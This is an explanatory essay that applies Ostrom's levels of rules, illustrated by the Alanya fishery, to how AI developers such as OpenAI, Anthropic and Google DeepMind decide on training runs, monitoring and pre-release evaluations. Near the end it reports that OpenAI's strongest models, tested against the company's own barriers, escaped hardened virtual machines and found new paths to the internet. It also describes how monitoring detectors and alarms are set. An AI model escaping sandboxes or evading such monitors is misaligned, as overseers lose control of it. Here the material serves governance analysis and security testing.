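# Ostrom's operational and collective-choice rules applied to AI developers: who decides the rules for training runs and evaluations

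## Ostrom's levels: rules for acting and rules for making rules

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people who share a natural resource govern its use. She mainly studied common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds and irrigation systems. It is hard to exclude people from these resources, and one person's use leaves less for others. Many scholars expected users to ruin such resources unless a government took control or someone divided them into private property. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) collected cases in which users had written and enforced their own rules, some for centuries, along with cases in which they had tried and failed. She shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009, largely for this research.

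Ostrom's book separates rules about what users do from rules about who makes, changes and interprets those rules. In a fishery, a limit on the size of nets is a rule of the first kind, and the procedure for voting on that limit is a rule of the second. The distinction also applies to companies that build the most advanced AI systems. A company may require its staff to test a system before release, and somebody inside or outside the company has the power to change that requirement. The book's first chapter describes a smaller setting, where the distinction is easier to see.

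### The fishers of Alanya

Alanya is a town on Turkey's Mediterranean coast. In the years Ostrom describes, about 100 fishers worked its inshore waters, mostly in two- or three-person boats. About half belonged to a local cooperative. The seabed drops steeply, so there are few places to set a net, and some are much better than others. As the number of fishers grew in the 1960s, boats crowded the good sites and kept fish from reaching one another's nets, and some quarrels turned violent.

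The fishers settled on a lottery with a rotation. Each September they list every licensed fisher in Alanya, including those outside the cooperative, and every usable site. The sites are spaced so that a net at one does not block fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day from January to May. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so every boat gets an equal chance at them. Berkes, whose fieldwork was Ostrom's source for the case, reports in *Making the Commons Work* (1992) that 37 boats rotated through 34 sites in 1983. A crew that had finished its round had three days to mend nets, fish deeper water or stay in port.

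Policing this costs almost nothing, because the fisher whose turn it is at a prime site will be there early and will find any intruder. Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, put the point in terms of game theory. Let *v₁* be the value of the catch at a good site and *v₂* its value at a poor one. Let *r* be the share of the good catch that an intruder keeps when two boats crowd the site, and *p* the chance that the rightful holder detects the intruder and sends the boat home with nothing. A fisher assigned to the poor site does better to stay there as long as

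(1 − *p*) × *r* × *v₁* < *v₂*.

In fisheries of this type, the best sites yield more than twice as much as the worst, so a fisher would gain by trespassing if nobody were watching and two boats split the catch evenly. But the sites are small and their holders visit them daily, so *p* is close to 1 and the left side is almost zero. Rotation also deters trespassing, because a fisher who stays on someone else's site wrongs a different neighbor every day.

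A largely informal group of fishers made this rule. They met in a coffeehouse, each endorsed the list of sites, and they left copies with the mayor and the gendarmerie, the rural police. They adjusted the system by trial and error over more than a decade. Ostrom credits members of the cooperative with starting the experiment in the early 1970s. Berkes dates the lottery to the late 1960s and adds that its organizers were cooperative members, but the cooperative itself had no formal part in it.

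Turkey's Aquatic Resources Act of 1971 provided for the licensing of commercial fishers, a minimum mesh size for nets and a ban on trawling within three miles of the coast. It also gave cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", a clause the organizers read broadly and cited as their authority. By Berkes's dates, the lottery is older than the Act, so the Act cannot have created it, but the clause gave it limited legitimacy. The fishers could shame violators and occasionally threatened violence, but the organizers conceded in private that striking a name off the list would exceed their authority and would not hold up in law.

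Local fishers remember the state playing a larger part. *Ortak Malların Yönetilmesi ve Ortakların Trajedisi* (Çelik and Sağbaş 2020), a Turkish study, draws on long interviews with nine Alanya fishers. In its account, local notables held the best grounds during the 1960s, and other fishers founded the cooperative in 1969 to break that hold. The notables refused to join until the founders went to the gendarmerie and had them enrolled by force of law. The memories are old and one interviewee headed the cooperative, so the account calls for some caution. Still, Berkes also notes that the rotation benefited everyone except those who had once monopolized the prime sites. The fishers' own rule may well have needed public force at the start, even though they policed it themselves afterwards.

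### Three levels of rules

In her second chapter, Ostrom defines an institution as a set of working rules, meaning rules that people know, monitor and enforce in practice. This excludes laws that everyone ignores, but an agreement that no court would uphold can still qualify, as Alanya's rotation did.

Ostrom sorts these rules into three levels and credits the scheme to "The Three Worlds of Action", a 1982 work she wrote with Larry Kiser. Kiser and Ostrom (1987), in *Reflections on the Elements of Institutional Analysis*, described that earlier work as an attempt to integrate research on institutions by economists, political scientists, anthropologists, lawyers and others. The 1982 work became an early stage of the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, the general method that Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University later developed. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and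 the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, sums up governance as determining "who can do what to whom, and on whose authority", which also explains why one level is not enough.

Operational rules directly govern what participants do. They set when, where and how people may draw on the resource, who monitors whom, what information people must share and what the penalty is for a breach. Use (which Ostrom calls "appropriation"), provision, monitoring and enforcement all take place at this level. Provision means building and maintaining the resource, which includes limiting the harvest to a rate the resource can sustain. Alanya's daily rotation along the coast is an operational rule about use, and it did little for provision. In the mid-1980s fishers began to carry echo-sounders, which helped them find the red snapper they caught in summer, when the rotation did not apply. Berkes found that they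 had depleted the snapper by 1987.

Collective-choice rules govern who makes, changes and interprets operational rules, and how. They cover policy-making, management and adjudication. In Alanya these took place at the September meeting, which worked by consent, with everyone who wanted to fish the good sites endorsing the list. Adjudication belongs at this level because even simple rules need interpreting. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that each irrigator must send one individual for one day to help clean the canals. Someone has to decide whether a small child counts as an individual and whether four hours count as a day, and those decisions shape the rule as well as apply it. Ostrom calls any situation in which people make such decisions an arena, whether it is a legislature or a coffeehouse. Several arenas usually affect one set of operational rules.

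Constitutional rules determine who may take part in making the collective-choice rules, and how. At this level people design and govern the rule-making body, rule on disputes about its powers and amend its terms. In Alanya these rules included the Act's clause on cooperatives and the practice of admitting every licensed fisher to the draw. Participants also had to meet an unwritten condition of knowing the named sites, which people learned by serving on a boat, according to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), a case file at Arizona State University. One fisher told Berkes that a guest worker who came back from Germany in a Mercedes and wanted to fish would have no chance.

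A rule's level depends on the setting and on what the rule does there, not on the rank of government that made it or the kind of document that contains it. Turkey's Aquatic Resources Act, for example, sets a mesh size, which is an operational rule for every net fisher in the country. The Act also has a clause on local arrangements, which worked as a constitutional rule in Alanya. For the country as a whole, the legislature that passed the Act was a collective-choice arena.

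### How rules change

One of Ostrom's two general claims about movement between levels is that people change the rules at any level within a deeper set of rules that stays fixed for the time being. Alanya's fishers could revise the list of sites in September because they already accepted who could come to the meeting and what an endorsement meant. If they had reopened those questions at the same time, they would have had no procedure for settling anything. Critics had objected that a theory of how people choose rules must always assume some further rules. Ostrom accepts this and answers that the further rules can be analyzed separately, just as people can choose them on another occasion. College sports leagues, for example, play a season under one set of rules and consider changes when it ends.

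The other claim is that deeper rules are usually harder to change, which makes it easier for people to predict one another. Alanya's fishers could change the rotation by agreement among neighbors, while amending the Act would have required a national legislature. The effects of deeper changes are also harder to work out. To choose between a governing body of five members and one of nine, an irrigation association has to guess what each body would decide, and then what users would do under those decisions.

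Alanya's later history fits the pattern. The lottery, an operational rule, lapsed in the early 2000s because falling interest in fishing made it unnecessary, but the cooperative survived and about 50 people still fished, according to Çelik and Sağbaş's interviews. Kaivanto writes that tourism had displaced fishing completely by 2005, which is hard to reconcile with those interviews. Ostrom's claim is only about what usually happens, though. A constitutional rule isn't hard to change by definition, and a founder who answers to nobody could rewrite one in an afternoon.

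Ostrom writes that people with no authority to organize and govern themselves "are stuck in a single-tier world". They can act only at the operational level, where the structure of their problem is fixed and the best they can do is choose a good strategy within it. Others make collective choices on their behalf in ministries, legislatures and courts that they do not control. Ostrom criticizes much of the earlier theory for studying only the operational level, and so treating all users as if they were in this position.

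In several countries, the state nationalized forests that villages had long owned and regulated, and the villagers lost the power to make rules. Ostrom cites Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India as places where researchers documented disastrous effects. Some of the national agencies wrote elaborate regulations but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and paid the foresters they had so little that bribes became a common supplement. Forests where villagers had restrained their own cutting and excluded outsiders became open to anyone.

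Self-governing users, by contrast, move between the operational and collective-choice levels. A fisher acts at the operational level when setting a net at the day's assigned site, and at the collective-choice level when arguing in September that the list needs another site. Ostrom compares this to managers in a firm, who sometimes produce goods with existing technology and sometimes invest in developing new technology. The level of a decision therefore depends on what the decision changes, not on the job title of the person making it.

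### The eight design principles

Ostrom looked for what long-lasting institutions had in common, using mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The specific rules differed a great deal from place to place. What all of the cases shared was a set of seven features, and the larger and more complex ones had an eighth. Ostrom called these features design principles:

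1. It is clear who may draw on the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.
2. Rules on use fit local conditions, and fit what users must contribute in labor, materials or money.
3. Most of the people "affected by the operational rules" can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Users who break a rule are likely to face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offense.
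6. Users and their officials have quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. The rights of users "to devise their own institutions are not challenged by external governmental authorities".
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organize use, provision, monitoring, enforcement, conflict resolution and governance "in multiple layers of nested enterprises".

Ostrom described her list of principles as "still quite speculative" and declined to call them necessary conditions. Researchers have since tested them on many more cases.

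Principles 3, 7 and 8 concern rule-making. One reason to let users change the rules (principle 3) is that people who deal every day with one another and with the fish or the water can adapt a rule to the place, and they learn which rules they have the resources to enforce. Ostrom does not think that people will always follow rules they helped write. Agreeing in advance is easy, but keeping the agreement is much harder in a drought, when a neighbor's water is within reach, so the users in every long-lived case also invest in monitoring and sanctions.

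Recognition from outside (principle 7) can be minimal. In many inshore fisheries the fishers make and enforce their own rules without formal jurisdiction, which can work as long as officials accept the rules as legitimate. Where officials believe that only they may set rules, a fisher who dislikes a local rule can ask them to overturn it. Alanya's fishers had just enough recognition, since the mayor and the gendarmerie took the signed list each year.

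Nesting (principle 8) matters when problems differ by scale. In the Spanish *huertas* (irrigated farming districts), irrigators organize in three or four layers, with local, regional and national governments above them. Farmers who share a small canal have different problems from those who share the larger canal that feeds it, and the works that divert the river affect them all. Ostrom argues that a system with rules for one layer but not the others is incomplete and may not last.

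### From fishers to AI developers

Applying these levels to AI requires a few more terms. A developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A training run is the computation that produces a model or a new version of it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to inform a safety decision. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give serious help with building a biological weapon needs tighter security before deployment. A safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds, tests and safeguards.

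A requirement to run a given evaluation before release is an operational rule, like the rule for moving from site to site each day. Someone wrote the requirement, and someone has the power to change it. A law or corporate charter either gives them those powers or leaves the powers with them by default. The question is who makes each of these decisions today, inside a developer, among developers and in law.

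It is also uncertain whether the comparison holds. Ostrom's third principle refers to the people "affected by the operational rules". In Alanya, the people bound by the rules and the people harmed by bad ones were largely the same hundred fishers. AI developers are rival companies, and most of the people their mistakes could harm work for none of them. A scheme based largely on fishers, herders and irrigators may still sort AI developers' decisions correctly, but it is much less certain that giving the participants rule-making power would protect everyone else.

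## How to place a decision on a level, worked on a training run

Ostrom defined the levels but gave no method for placing an unfamiliar decision on one of them. The four steps below turn her definitions into such a method, though their order and wording are not hers.

1. Name the group whose rules are at issue. It may be the staff of one developer, or several developers together.
2. Ask whether the decision acts on the world or changes a rule. A decision that only acts on the world, such as starting a training run, is operational.
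3. If the decision changes a rule, ask what that rule governs. It may govern what people do, how the group makes its rules, or who may belong to the body that settles how the group makes its rules.
4. Check that it is a working rule, one that people enforce in practice.

The third step needs care because the decision to adopt a rule is one level above the rule itself. A requirement to test a model halfway through training is an operational rule, but adopting it is a collective choice. A requirement that the board approve all such changes is a collective-choice rule, and adopting it is a constitutional choice. Strictly, choosing a constitutional rule belongs to a fourth level, which Ostrom (2005) calls "metaconstitutional" in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*. She adds that three levels are enough for most practical purposes, so it is simplest to count these decisions as constitutional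 too.

*The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) uses Ostrom's levels to compare how the governments of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates adopt AI. Training runs are a different kind of case, and one developer's recent decisions are a good example.

### OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026

OpenAI had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant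 to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

All of these decisions were operational. They changed what the computers were doing, and a pause does not by itself change any rule.

OpenAI also began to require a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. These requirements are operational rules because they govern how teams run models, so adopting them was a collective choice.

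Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023. Rewriting thresholds and safeguards is a collective-choice decision too. If the new text changes who must approve later revisions, that change is constitutional.

The classification of Astra is harder to place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI applied this threshold without changing it. But the threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", and someone had to judge how many systems count as "many". That sort of interpretation is a collective choice, as it was with the irrigators' day of canal work.

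### Telling a rule from a norm

The fourth step matters because developers publish many statements that look like rules. Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford published a grammar for such statements in 1995 and revised it for Ostrom's 2005 book. The grammar divides a statement into up to five parts: who it applies to; whether they must, must not or may do something; the action itself; when and where the statement applies; and the consequence of breaking it (the "or else").

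A shared strategy specifies only who does what and when. In Crawford and Ostrom's example, two people on the phone both expect the caller to ring back if the line drops. A norm adds a "must", "must not" or "may", like the sign on an office microwave telling people to clean up their own mess. A rule also has an "or else". For example, villagers must keep their animals from trampling the irrigation channels, or else pay a fine.

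Crawford and Ostrom count a written penalty as an "or else" only if it meets three conditions. The group must have chosen the penalty in a collective-choice arena. Another rule or norm must permit or require somebody to impose it, since people may not ordinarily fine their neighbors or impound their livestock. Somebody must also have the job of watching for breaches. The state need not be involved, and the penalty can be the loss of a permission instead of a fine.

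When OpenAI issued this version of its framework in 2025, it summarized the requirement for training by saying that systems that reach Critical capability "require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". The table below divides that sentence into its parts and includes a requirement OpenAI announced in August 2026.

| Part | Safeguards for Critical systems | Security for Astra workloads |
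|---|---|---|
| Who | Not stated, so by default everyone in the group | Teams whose workloads involve Astra or cyber models |
| Must or may | Must ("require") | Must ("require") |
| What | Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks | Meet the strictest level of security |
| When | During development, once a system reaches Critical capability | Whenever they run such a workload |
| Or else | Not stated | The workload stays paused |

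The first statement is a norm with respect to OpenAI's duties as a company. It sets no consequence for continuing to train without the safeguards, and it assigns nobody outside the company to check. The wording also obscures who has the duty, because the subject of the sentence is "systems", which cannot have duties.

For a research team inside OpenAI, the same sentence may be closer to a rule. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The team faces an "or else" if it knows that leadership would refuse to let the work continue.

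The requirement for Astra workloads passes the test more clearly. OpenAI reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and in mid-August a significant number were still paused because they had not met the new standard. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not name the people who made the decisions. Still, a team whose workload remained paused would have known the requirement and been affected by it.

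Some published statements only propose rules and are not yet norms. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Because it says what should be required, the statement is a proposal for a rule, but it may work as a norm in the meantime if the teams concerned already feel bound by it.

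The "or else" can also come from outside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It noted that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current law, and any penalty for breaking those may have to come from within OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) similarly calls its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "voluntary". This means that no outsider forced the company to adopt the policy, but staff may or may not be bound by it.

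A rule containing "may" needs the same scrutiny as one containing "must". Suppose a developer's policy permits any engineer to halt a run. Crawford and Ostrom would call this a right only if somebody else has a duty to respect the halt. Without that duty, a manager could restart the run without breaking any rule.

### What the "or else" adds

Crawford and Ostrom use a simple game to show how norms and rules change behavior. An adapted version can describe two developers that each decide whether to finish a safety test before they continue training. Each gets *c* if both finish the test and *d* if both skip it. If only one skips, it gets 1 and the other gets 0, where 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. Without a norm or rule, each developer does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, although both would prefer *c* to *d*.

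A norm changes the payoffs. Let *δₒ* be what a developer gains from obeying it, such as pride or a good reputation, and *δ_b* what it loses from breaking it, such as shame or a bad reputation. A developer that expects its rival to test will then test as well if

*δₒ* + *δ_b* > 1 − *c*.

The right side is what a developer gains by skipping the test while its rival completes it. The reputational part of the left side counts only if others find out what the developer did.

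A rule adds a penalty, *f*, but the penalty only falls if one person reports the breach and another imposes the sanction. If *q* is the chance that both happen, the condition becomes

*δₒ* + *δ_b* + *q* × *f* > 1 − *c*.

A heavy penalty that nobody will impose has a *q* of zero, so it adds nothing and the developers again rely on the norm. Crawford and Ostrom think a norm can hold for some time in a small, stable community, but they warn that newcomers who do not share it can quickly undo it, since a few visible breaches may set off many more.

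### Seven types of rule

Ostrom and Crawford also sort rules by the part of a situation they affect. There are seven types, and a training run can involve all of them:

- Position rules create roles. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group exists because of a position rule.
- Boundary rules settle who may enter or leave a role. Members of that group, for example, are internal safety leaders.
- Choice rules set out what someone in a role must, must not or may do at a given point. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".
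- Aggregation rules determine whose agreement a decision needs. At OpenAI the advisory group recommends and the leadership decides, so the group has a voice but no veto.
- Information rules cover who must tell what to whom, and how quickly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces something concerning.
- Payoff rules attach costs and rewards to actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A rule that charged this to each research team's budget would be a payoff rule.
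- Scope rules specify outcomes and leave the method open. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risks during development is one.

The rule types also apply to norms. The 30-minute instruction has the form of a choice rule, but OpenAI states no consequence for teams that ignore it, so as published it is a norm.

Scope rules suit a technology that changes quickly, because a developer can adopt better safeguards without rewriting the rule. But Ostrom suggests that regulators may use them less often because enforcing them means measuring performance, which is harder than checking whether someone took a forbidden action. An inspector can see whether a team paused a run, but someone has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently" reduced a risk, and whoever does so holds a good deal of the power.

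Aggregation rules have to specify what happens when a group fails to agree. Ostrom cites experiments by Grether, Isaac and Plott in which groups had to agree unanimously on how to allocate airport landing slots. The results depended strongly on what would happen if they didn't agree. In one version everyone kept their existing slots, in another the slots were assigned at random, and in a third the participants with the most slots lost some to those with few or none. Similarly, if the members of a safety committee must all agree before they can stop a training run, one member can keep it going by refusing to agree, whereas if they must all agree before it can continue, one member can stop it.

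When part of a situation has no rule, Ostrom assumes that people may do whatever is physically possible, at least in a legal system that permits whatever it does not forbid. If no rule covers the launch of a training run, whoever controls the chips decides whether to launch it.

Any of the seven types can occur at any of the three levels. The word "collective" often causes confusion, because a decision's level depends on what it acts on, not on how many people make it. If twelve people vote to stop a run, they make an operational decision, because their vote acts on the run. A chief executive acting alone who changes the stopping rule makes a collective choice, because the new rule governs what a whole group does afterwards.

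Outside the big developers, *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses the seven types to classify the rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source projects whose software people use to build and train AI models. It covers 109 documents and more than 1,700 recorded changes. Rules about workflow, such as how to submit code, generally appeared earlier and changed more often, while many of the rules about roles and hierarchy appeared later and then changed less. This only loosely fits Ostrom's view that deeper rules change more slowly. A rule about roles is not always a rule about rule-making, and the study covers what the projects wrote down, which may differ from what they did.

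### Rights to use and rights to decide

The levels also separate two kinds of rights. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), list five rights that people can hold over a shared resource. Two are operational-level rights. Access is the right to enter the resource, and withdrawal is the right to take something from it, such as fish or water. The other three are collective-choice rights. Management is the right to regulate use and make improvements, exclusion is the right to decide who gets access, and alienation is the right to sell or lease those two rights.

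Schlager and Ostrom call someone with only the rights of access and withdrawal an authorized user. Adding the right of management makes that person a claimant, then adding exclusion makes them a proprietor, and adding alienation makes them an owner.

Use rights can be valuable without giving their holder any say over the rules. Alaska's salmon and herring fishers can freely transfer their permits, but the state legislature designed the permit system and a commission decides how many permits there are. The fishers are only authorized users, because the right to sell a permit does not include any power to change its terms.

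A researcher who may submit training jobs to a developer's computing cluster is an authorized user, who withdraws computing time as a fisher withdraws fish. Two researchers might swap their time slots every week without gaining any influence over which jobs run first. The managers who decide that, and who set security conditions, hold the right of management. OpenAI exercised that right in August when it gave safety and alignment workloads priority in the move to its more secure environments. Whoever decides which staff and partners may use the cluster holds the right of exclusion, and whoever can sell or lease control of it holds the right of alienation.

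The same rights apply to a finished model, although one person's use of a model does not deplete it as fishing depletes a fishery. An outside tester who is allowed only to question a model is an authorized user. The tester can find a serious problem but has no authority to change a threshold or delay a release. A developer that owns its chips and its model starts with all five rights, except any that a law or contract removes. How it divides them among its own people is a separate question.

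### Ten decisions about a training run

The table below applies the first three steps to decisions that come up before, during and after a run. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, which developers or lawmakers can use to decide which models need tests.

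| Decision | What it settles | Level within one developer | Status in a group of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a run | An act | Operational | One member's act |
| Stop the run at a checkpoint | An act | Operational | One member's act |
| Secure the weights | An act | Operational | One member's act |
| Use the model internally to build its successor | An act | Operational | One member's act |
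| Set the compute figure that triggers tests | An operational rule | Collective choice | One member's act, or a collective choice if members set a joint figure |
| Change that figure | An operational rule | Collective choice | The same as for setting it |
| Exempt a run from the tests | How an operational rule applies | Collective choice, if it takes judgment | One member's act, or a collective choice if members judge the case jointly |
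| Decide who votes on the figure | A collective-choice rule | Constitutional | One member's internal affair, or constitutional if the vote is joint |
| Decide how to count the votes | A collective-choice rule | Constitutional | One member's internal affair, or constitutional if the vote is joint |
| Decide who may join the body that sets voting procedures | A constitutional rule | Constitutional | Constitutional, if the question is which companies may join |

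A decision's level doesn't depend on its importance. Using a model to build its successor is an operational decision, yet it may have larger consequences than anything else in the table. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't require a public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Collective-choice decisions set the rules for that stage, but each decision to use the model inside the company is operational.

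The entries on voting cover votes about a rule. If the vote is on whether to stop a particular run, an operational rule determines who votes, and setting that rule is a collective choice.

### The level depends on the group

The last two columns of the table differ because a company can be a whole group or a single member of one. Suppose a developer's board votes that every training run above a certain amount of compute must stop for tests. For the developer's staff, this is an operational rule made by collective choice. For a group of rival developers, it is one member's decision about how to behave, and the others have no duty to follow it.

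Schlager and Ostrom distinguish a rule, which has to apply to more than one participant, from a strategy, which is a plan that one individual adopts for their own future actions. Ostrom allows organizations to count as participants, so when the group consists of companies, a company with thousands of employees is a single participant.

The same applies to a fishing crew. If a three-person crew in Alanya agreed to be home by dusk and fined anyone who kept the boat out late, they would have a rule, but it would bind only them. The other crews in the rotation would see only a boat that goes home early, and they could stay out as late as before, however carefully the first crew enforced its rule.

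Several developers could settle on the same compute figure without sharing a rule. If each one tests at that point because it finds this prudent and expects the others to do the same, they have a shared strategy. If they also think they ought to test then, they have a norm. They would have a rule only if they jointly agreed on the figure and a penalty, and assigned people to check compliance and impose the penalty. Ostrom gives a similar example of a collective choice, in which all the firms in an industry agree on a standard for all of them to use.

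Anthropic's policy contains statements of both kinds. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. This commitment covered only Anthropic. When the company issued a substantially revised policy in February 2026, it made a collective choice for its own staff, and no other developer needed to agree. The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for safety across the industry. These concern the larger group, but they will become a norm there only if other developers come to share them.

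AI developers "governing themselves" can therefore mean that each company makes its own rules or that companies jointly make rules that bind them all. A developer may have a careful internal procedure, with an advisory committee, a board vote and written reasons for each change, while the industry has no way to make a rule that binds two companies. In Ostrom's terms, such companies would be self-governing internally but would remain at the operational level in their dealings with one another.

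### Waivers, emergencies and technical settings

Some decisions, most commonly waivers, are hard to place even when the group is clear. For example, a team might ask to skip a test that takes three weeks. If the policy lists an exception and the facts plainly meet it, whoever grants the waiver is only applying the rule, so the decision is operational. If that person has to work out what the exception covers, they are interpreting the rule, which is a collective choice.

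A waiver that the policy doesn't provide for is either a breach of the rule or an unannounced change to it, and the next request will usually show which. If a second team can skip the test by citing the first team's waiver, the working rule has changed, even though the written policy hasn't.

People may not notice when they move from following rules to making them. Ostrom describes a boss who asks an employee, "How about changing the way we do X?" If they talk it over and agree on a better way, they have made that move in an ordinary conversation. She also points out that the move takes little effort when the same people act at both levels. If a few executives at a developer approve both the training runs and the testing policy, they could excuse a run and amend the policy in the same meeting.

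Emergency decisions usually begin at the operational level. OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face incident by immediately stopping certain activity. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and over the following weeks it defined stronger security requirements for research workloads in general. This last step was rule-making, because it set requirements that any workload must satisfy.

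Whether an emergency measure ends by itself helps show which level it belongs on. When a two-week pause ends, the old rules still apply unless someone has changed them. In August, OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run had no end date. The company said it would first validate its safeguards and establish "more evidence of alignment". Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision sets the standard for that run and perhaps for later ones.

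A decision is easier to place on a level when people granted the authority for it in advance. A team that pauses a run after 30 minutes under OpenAI's instruction makes an operational decision, and the people who gave the team that instruction made a collective-choice decision.

Technical settings are hard to place because there are many of them and developers leave most to engineers. Most settings are clearly operational, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training adjusts the model. Choosing it gives nobody a new duty. But some settings are parts of rules. In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible concerns to more powerful automated investigators. Whoever sets the detectors' sensitivity influences when the alarm goes off, and so when the teams must investigate or pause.

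In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, that sensitivity is part of the "when". Changing it is a collective choice, even if one engineer does it by editing a settings file, and the permission that lets the engineer do so is a collective-choice rule. Anyone who wants to know who can loosen a developer's safety rules would have to check permissions like this as well as the published framework.

Crawford and Ostrom point out that a rule can forbid only what is physically possible. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments for training and testing the company's models. An engineer who cuts off the internet there changes what is physically possible without making a rule, but a requirement that every team use such an environment is an operational rule. The physical barrier can reduce the need for rules, but only as far as it holds. When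 OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own barriers, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. The company therefore still needs rules about who checks the barriers and who must stop a run when one fails.

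## Testing and release: who picks the test, sets the threshold and reads the result

Before a developer releases a model, it tests what the model can do and uses the results to decide whether to strengthen safeguards or delay the release. This process involves at least seven decisions, though people often describe it as a single step in which a model passes or fails its safety tests. Different people may make these decisions, and they do not all belong to the same level in Ostrom's framework.

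### Seven decisions before a release

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Someone must decide:

1. what to test for;
2. how hard to try to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation;
3. what score counts as crossing the capability threshold;
4. who runs the test;
5. who interprets the result;
6. what must follow if the model crosses the threshold;
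7. who may override that consequence.

Running a test is an operational choice, and so is adding a question to it. Collective choices set the standing rules on which abilities to test, how hard to try to draw them out, who does the testing, which score matters and what follows from the result. Deciding who interprets results, or who may waive a consequence, is a constitutional choice.

The table below shows who makes each decision at three developers. Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's framework is version 2, dated April 15, 2025, which the company was rewriting in the summer of 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is version 3.1, published on April 17.

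Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member in charge of carrying out its policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees separate from the board. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are its capability thresholds. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table's Google column draws partly on two outside sources. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, found that the framework still relies on internal judgment. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, summarizes the framework's approval procedure.

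| Decision | Level within one developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test for | Collective choice | The policy lists four thresholds, and staff experts choose tests | The framework lists three areas, and staff choose tests | The framework lists Critical Capability Levels, and staff choose tests |
| How hard to try | Collective choice | Staff experts, who must make a "significant effort" | Staff, who aim to match a realistic attacker | Internal judgment |
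| What score counts | Collective choice | No fixed score; the chief executive and RSO judge an argument | No fixed score; advisers recommend and leadership decides | Internal judgment |
| Who runs the test | Collective choice to assign, operational to run | Staff, and outsiders "as appropriate" | Staff, and outsiders whom OpenAI invites | Staff, and outsiders where "required or appropriate" |
| Who interprets the result | Constitutional to appoint the interpreter; collective choice to interpret, if it takes judgment | The chief executive and RSO | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides | An internal governance body |
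| What must follow | Collective choice | Whatever the chief executive and RSO decide, with duties to delay in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release at the High threshold, and during development at Critical | A safety case that the governance body approves before broad release |
| Who may override | Constitutional to appoint; collective choice to override, unless the policy lists the exception | The chief executive and RSO, with the board and Trust in one case | Leadership, whose decisions the board may reverse | Internal judgment |

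Company insiders have the final say in every row. Outsiders run some of the tests and comment on some of the results, but none of the three frameworks gives them a vote.

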